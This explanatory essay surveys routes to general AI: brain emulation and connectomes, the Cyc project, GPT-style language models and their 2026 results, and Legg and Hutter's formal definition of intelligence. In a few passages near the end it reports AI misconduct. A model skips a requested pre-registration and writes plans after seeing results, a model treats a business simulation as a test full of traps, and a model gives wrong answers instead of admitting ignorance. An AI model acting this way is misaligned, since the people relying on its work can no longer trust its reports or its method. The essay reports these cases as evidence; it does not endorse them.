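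Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, which is why emulation starts from the tissue:

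1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons, often with proteins that glow when a cell is active. They may also switch chosen neurons on with light and watch how the others respond.
2. **Preserve and image.** They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. **Trace.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
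4. **Infer behaviour.** Modellers work out what makes each cell fire, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change with experience.
5. **Simulate.** They run the model, preferably in a simulated body, and compare it with the animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording is less advanced than tracing. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, so modellers have to guess much of what they need for step 4.

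### The roundworm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work on slices from five worms, but nearly forty years later there was still no full emulation.

OpenWorm, a collaboration that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons send signals to its muscles but get no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It has 96 muscles and 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half of the real worm's, and it reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards an attractive chemical. Its builders had no measurements of most synapse strengths, so they adjusted the strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Carlsmith around 2020 that no model captured even 50% of what the worm's nervous system does.

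One reason for the slow progress is that signals don't always follow the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The wiring also varies between worms, and as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two of the same age.

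Zanichelli and colleagues attribute much of the delay to poor tools for recording and controlling neurons, which have improved a lot recently. That is plausible, but the worm's nervous system is by far the smallest that anyone has seriously tried to emulate.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used it to simulate more than 127,000 of the neurons with a very simple model. The voltage *V*ᵢ of neuron *i* drifts back towards a resting value *V*₀ while input *g*ᵢ from other neurons pushes it up or down:

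*τ* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

The constant *τ* sets how fast the voltage responds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time neuron *j* fires, it changes the input to neuron *i* by *W* × *A*ᵢⱼ, and the change fades. *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits other cells. *W* is the same across the whole brain and is the only parameter that Shiu's team fitted. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

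The team checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91% were correct. For example, the model correctly predicted that one little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding. This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal of a fly's behaviour.

But the tests covered two well-studied circuits, and the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, though many real ones fire spontaneously. It has no direct electrical connections between cells, and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that fly brains are very similar between individuals, and that wiring determines what they do more than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning has a larger role. A method that works for flies may therefore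 do worse on mice or people.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which produced several behaviours. Two weeks later, other researchers made a virtual fly's body move with a network based on a worm's connectome (its neural wiring), according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A moving body is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied the fly's brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

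A connectome of a male fly followed in September 2026. It has over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulated brain can now send signals to a body along the fly's own wiring. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the fly brain playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find. The Beat Saber player had trained so heavily on one track that it failed on others, and it made little use of its visual input. He writes that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem.

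### Mice and people

The largest dense wiring diagram of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. This piece contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many as the fly's. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, they have fully corrected the tracing of 104 out of about 16,000 neurons.

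The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust estimated that a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and need $7–21 billion for corrections alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, estimates that the job would now take about $100 million and five years, thanks to better tracing software and to methods that enlarge the tissue and colour each neuron differently. It describes a human emulation as "likely in the next few decades".

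Some simulations are already much larger than any connectome. In 2025 a team ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. German researchers have run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has, on the JUPITER supercomputer. But nobody has traced the wiring at either scale, so the modellers have to fill it in from averages and general rules. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the physicist Thomas Nowotny says "we can't make simulations of the brain", even though simulations can be as large as one.

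Even a complete human connectome traced from electron microscope images would show where synapses are, but not exactly how strong or fast they are. It would also reveal little about which receptors and ion channels each cell has, or how connections change during learning. Nobody knows how much of this missing detail an emulation needs. Better tracing may solve most of the problem if counting synapses is nearly enough, as it was for the fly's feeding circuit. But if each cell's chemistry matters, researchers will need measurements they cannot yet make across a whole brain.

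### How many operations per second

The computing power needed also depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, for a model that treats groups of neurons together, to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Experts at the Oxford workshop mostly expected the requirement to be between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whether or not the program works like a brain. His main method is to count the signals that cross synapses.

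- **Synapses.** The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total.
- **Firing rate.** He assumes that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but firing uses energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
- **Cost per signal.** The simplest model adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, partly because a real signal rises and fades over several milliseconds.

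Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model like the one in the fly simulation takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, well inside the range. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million per neuron, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in total. Some artificial networks that imitate single neurons very accurately take between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰, which would raise the total to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹. Carlsmith gives these less weight because such a network may be a very inefficient way to do a neuron's job.

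He compared the result with three other methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Find the computing needed to do the job of one part, such as the retina, and scale up | about 10¹⁴ calculations per second (Hans Moravec, 1988) |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power supply by the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit | at most about 10²² bit erasures per second |
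| Communication | Estimate how fast the brain moves signals, then use the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |

The functional method assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The limit method gives only an upper bound, but that is enough to rule out the most extreme estimates. Simulating every molecule in the brain may take 10⁴³ FLOP per second, but a brain running on 20 watts cannot do nearly that much useful computation.

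Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are one person's judgements, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His estimates are of how much computing power would be sufficient, and a better design than the brain's might need less.

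### A chip, a data centre and a missing program

When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision, five times his central estimate for the brain. A data centre with 100,000 of them has a peak speed of about 5 × 10²⁰, close to his pessimistic figure.

Memory is a tighter limit than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, simulating a human brain would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips, which would also have to exchange signals very quickly. Companies already run larger machines than this.

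So the hardware for a human-level program may well exist already, but a computer also needs the right program to be intelligent. Finding the right weights for a neural network means running it many times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training.

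Nobody knows what the ratio would be for a program that matches the brain. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second their brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP. The data centre above could do that in roughly half an hour at full speed. But a child's brain starts with structure and ways of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers who don't know what these are may need far more computation to make up for lacking them. An emulation of an adult brain would not need this extra computation, because the adult has already done the learning, but someone would have to be able to measure what that learning changed in the brain.

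## Hand-written knowledge and learned models: Cyc and the GPT line

Engineers who don't copy a brain have to get a program's knowledge from somewhere else. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand as rules that a computer could reason with. OpenAI's GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models, which date from 2018, instead learn from huge amounts of text, as do similar models from other companies. Both approaches run on ordinary digital processors, and people have hoped that each would lead to general intelligence.

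### The General Problem Solver

Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell wrote an earlier program, the General Problem Solver, in 1957. It had a general method but very little knowledge. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery and a repair shop has batteries, so the next goal is to contact the shop.

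By 1969 the program could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and proofs in logic. But for each kind, a person had to describe the objects, list the possible actions and specify which actions reduce which differences. Long plans were also a problem, because the program had too little information to rule out most of the possible ones. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible plans of ten steps.

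### Cyc's bet on common sense

Lenat's early programs also ran short of knowledge. One of them, AM, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor EURISKO could invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much more.

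In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle such cases, and that a program would have to know something about police and demonstrators. But to learn about them by reading, a program would already have to understand sentences like this.

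Lenat's solution was to have people write down roughly a million basic facts by hand, the kind that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Once Cyc had these facts, he expected it to understand enough text to learn the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s.

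Cyc's staff wrote these facts in a formal language based on logic. The rule that people love their children looks like this:

∀*x* ∀*y* [Person(*x*) ∧ Parent(*x*, *y*) → Loves(*x*, *y*)]

It means that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*. A separate program, the inference engine, combines such rules to answer questions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example in which someone sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling:

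1. Assume the opposite, that the person is not smiling.
2. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
3. A first step is an important achievement, and people who see an event know who did what. So the person knows that someone they love has achieved something important.
4. Knowing this makes people happy, and happy people smile.
5. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes.

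The chain of steps also serves as an explanation that anyone can check. Most of the rules are true only by default. For example, the rule that parents love their children has exceptions. Cyc's builders first gave each rule a numerical degree of certainty, but the numbers became unmanageable when dozens of people were making them up. They switched to collecting and comparing arguments for and against each answer. They also attached rules to contexts, so that "you can usually see people's noses" doesn't apply in total darkness.

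Reasoning in such a rich language is very slow. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could work on any question, but Lenat found that over a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it. Around 2013 his team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores every chain of "is located in" links in advance, so it can check in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly and often wrote another reasoner. So people had to write much of Cyc's reasoning ability by hand, as well as its facts.

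### What Cyc became

*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion. Lenat had thought a thirtieth of that number would be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading, but it never did so on the scale he predicted. In 2001 he expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007 and to have read everything people know by about 2011.

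In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially finished, and a company called Lucid began to sell it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would find patients for clinical studies and explain each choice. This is a useful product, but much narrower than what Lenat had planned. Few researchers outside the company used Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which still argues for symbolic reasoning, suggests this may be because the system was closed.

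Cyc's failure is strong evidence that writing down common sense by hand is impractical, because its builders had four decades and steady funding, and they long ago passed their target of a million rules. It doesn't prove that nobody could ever write down enough.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

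P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The error on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* is 0.25, the error is 1.39, and if *p* is 0.9, it is 0.11. Training reduces the average error over billions or trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label the text first.

GPT models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each token, the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is and weights the information it takes from each one accordingly. A word near the start of a long document can therefore directly affect a prediction near the end.

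Predicting what comes next takes different skills in different texts. Continuing "The capital of Kenya is" takes geography, and continuing "17 × 6 =" takes arithmetic. Knowing where the pieces are helps with a record of a chess game, and working out who did it helps with a detective story. One set of weights has to handle all of these, and memorising answers does not help with new text, so training favours procedures that work in many cases.

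*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes this in a small network. They trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using only some of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others. After much more training it got the others right too, and the researchers found that its weights now carried out a general method based on sines and cosines.

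Larger models learned skills that nobody had chosen for them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on 8 million web pages after filtering out nearly all non-English pages. About 10 megabytes of French remained, and the model could translate French into English, though badly.

### The scaling law

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how the error falls as models grow in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

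*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

*L* is the average error per token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

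This is the error of a model that always chooses between about seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's older model Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it an error of 1.99. Chinchilla also did better on most tasks, although the two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that some of the fitted constants were inaccurate, but kept the same form of equation.

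The law let companies estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it. It also shows diminishing returns, since ten times as much data cuts the last term by a little under half. It predicts only the average error, not which skills a larger model will have.

### Examples in the prompt

GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. For example, a prompt might contain several English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, and the model would continue the pattern. Its weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. The ability probably comes from the training text, which is full of lists, tables and repeated formats whose next entry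 is easier to predict once the pattern is clear.

This mattered for generality because one model could now switch tasks without retraining. GPT-3 was still unreliable. It had learned something about addition, but not a method that worked for numbers of any length. Given examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, but it got only about 80% of three-digit sums and about 10% of five-digit sums right.

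It also correctly answered nearly 90% of a set of questions like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators. Some of the questions had appeared in its training data, but the researchers found that removing them from the set lowered the score only slightly. Lenat had been wrong to think that no statistical method could settle such cases.

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. OpenAI therefore trained later versions on answers people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's own answers. In a 2022 experiment, raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

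### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. For mathematics and programming, a computer can give the reward itself by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first well-known language model to rely heavily on this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. It works as follows:

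1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets a score *A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation), which compares it with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in solutions with negative scores less likely.

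If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect, while a problem the model always solves has none. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to more than 70% on a competition for strong American school students. Its solutions also became longer and started to include checks and second attempts, although the model was not directly rewarded for these changes.

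### Tools and long tasks

An agent is a model that can act by writing commands, such as a web search or a line of code. The harness runs each command and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes its next command. Repeating this loop lets the model test a program, read the error message and try again.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. Earlier systems summarised the work so far and lost details each time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can keep notes from one window to the next and search all the earlier ones. Harnesses can also run many agents together. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that a team of 1,000 Claude agents took 30 hours to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer could check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician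 at Imperial College London, had started a human project on the same theorem in 2024 with five years of funding.

### What these systems had achieved by late 2026

The largest change is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while its later model Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

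AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but they don't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

- **VP ≠ VNP.** On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with Lean versions. It had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".
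- **Quantum Yang–Mills theory.** In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but added that earlier human work deserved more credit.
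- **Gaps between primes.** For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped to lower it to 186.

Mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Results like these are beyond nearly all professional mathematicians, so the systems are well above human level on this kind of work for almost any comparison group.

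Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a set of 2,700 hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, across dozens of subjects in the sciences and humanities. When Long Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores rose partly because the early models had no tools and the exam's makers had deliberately kept questions that the models of the time got wrong. Even so, later models now answer most of the questions, which no single person could do because no one is an expert in so many subjects.

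The questions all have short, fixed answers. Scale AI wrote at the start that a high score would show expert knowledge but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

### Where they are still uneven

The same models do much worse at some ordinary professional work. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, thezvi lists scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures would be more informative with a score for lawyers on the same tasks. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, the testing company Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for stock, placed small orders that missed bulk discounts, and had trouble with memory. It also recognised the test and treated customer complaints and failing suppliers as traps, which may explain some of the poor result.

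In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes trying harder-to-score tasks. He asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field and write a paper on it. The paper estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the idea and research design were better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

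Mollick also asked the model for a website about a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. Each correction took the model a few minutes, but he had to notice every problem himself.

Anthropic's own tests found something similar in biology. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's report on "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant research or overestimating how new a small variation is. Models also still make things up. Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, had a hallucination rate of 55% on a test of factual knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. This means that when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one 55% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

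### Whether more scale is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that nothing fundamental is missing, and that larger training runs, better algorithms and better use of tools will be enough for AGI. On this view, current faults only show that models need more of each. The history of the field offers some support. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods making good use of more computation have repeatedly beaten those that build in human knowledge. Cyc, with its hand-written knowledge, is a good example of the latter.

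One objection is that the training text will run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that models would use up the world's stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because models generate their own practice material, but it works best when a computer can check the answer. Results in 2026 fit that pattern fairly well. Mathematics scores rose from poor to nearly perfect in a year, while the remaining faults are mostly in judgement and taste, which are hard to check. Work that is harder to check is also improving, however. Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, about twice the share of the best earlier models.

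Training on one kind of task may also fail to carry over to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved greatly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. This suggests that some of the gain came from practice on similar games, though the evidence is limited and other models have since overtaken Opus 5.

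### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human text limits a system to roughly what people already know. They want agents that learn over long periods by acting and seeing what happens, with rewards from the world rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. A health agent, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

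The new theorems of 2026 support their claim that practice with real feedback can take a system beyond its human examples. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that language models are a dead end, because the systems that found the proofs began as language models, and what they learned from human text gave reinforcement learning a good starting point. Learning over months from a patient's health or a company's sales is much less developed, partly because such rewards arrive slowly and have many causes.

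### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a good world model. A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that converts what it observes into a compact description and predicts the next description, instead of every word or pixel. It would then choose the action with the best predicted result. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied part of this idea. After training on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move unfamiliar objects.

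LeCun has also argued that errors must build up when a model produces one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of ruining the answer, the chance that *n* tokens are all fine is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, this is about 0.004%. The arithmetic is right, but errors are not independent or permanent, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Agents that work for 30 hours on one proof would be impossible if the argument held in practice.

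His claim about world models is only partly right. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Predicting text can therefore produce a world model, at least of a simple world. Fable 5.2 also did better than most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, even though it wasn't built mainly for robotics. That doesn't show that it could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and learning about physical things may still be much more efficient from video than from text.

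### Hybrids with symbolic reasoning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules. Lenat and Marcus argued that language models had unreliable knowledge and could not reason well. In their example, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. They proposed that a language model and a system like Cyc check each other. There may be an error if the model makes a claim that no chain of logic supports, or if the logic leads to a conclusion unlike anything people have written.

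Models have since learned to reason far better than Marcus's examples suggested, without a library of hand-written common sense. But Marcus can fairly point out that Lean is a symbolic system and makes the new proofs trustworthy in the way he and Lenat wanted. Combining a learned model with Lean works in mathematics because mathematicians can state precisely what counts as a valid step. Nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan or a reading of a poem. Cyc was an attempt to build something close to one for everyday life, and its history suggests that this will be difficult.

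### Continual learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so correcting it on one task doesn't change the weights it uses for the next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is a major obstacle to replacing human workers, who improve over months by absorbing feedback. Updating the weights after every task is not an easy solution, because the same weights store many skills and training on new material can damage old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

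Notes and longer context windows make up for part of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at finding the right items in texts of between half a million and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. Good notes can record a customer's preferences or why a repair failed. They are less suited to skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words, such as negotiating. In Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of running a business, Fable 5.2's weights don't change over the year.

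## A mathematical definition of general intelligence: Legg and Hutter

A system that proves new theorems but struggles to run a simulated vending-machine business may or may not count as general, depending on how much weight each task gets. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula that sets these weights mathematically, so they don't depend on what people happen to be good at. Shane Legg had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter had developed a theory of an ideal learning machine. They compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and computer science and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

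### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards because many agents can't follow instructions in words, just as a trainer can teach a dog a trick with treats alone.

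In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

An agent's result in an environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allowed only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.

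Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer can simulate, even if it involves chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

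To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have a very high one, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the intelligence *Υ* of an agent *π* is

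*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ*.

A toy example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist masters a button game but fails in the other two environments, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
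| Card game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.14** |

The specialist easily outscores the generalist, which would have to score about 0.89 in all three environments to overtake it. If each environment counted for a third, the generalist would win by 0.5 to 0.33. Under the original weights, an agent that mastered both the card game and the maze but failed the button game would get only 0.03. Which agent counts as the most intelligent therefore depends on the weights, and the formula can rank a specialist above a generalist if the speciality is simple enough.

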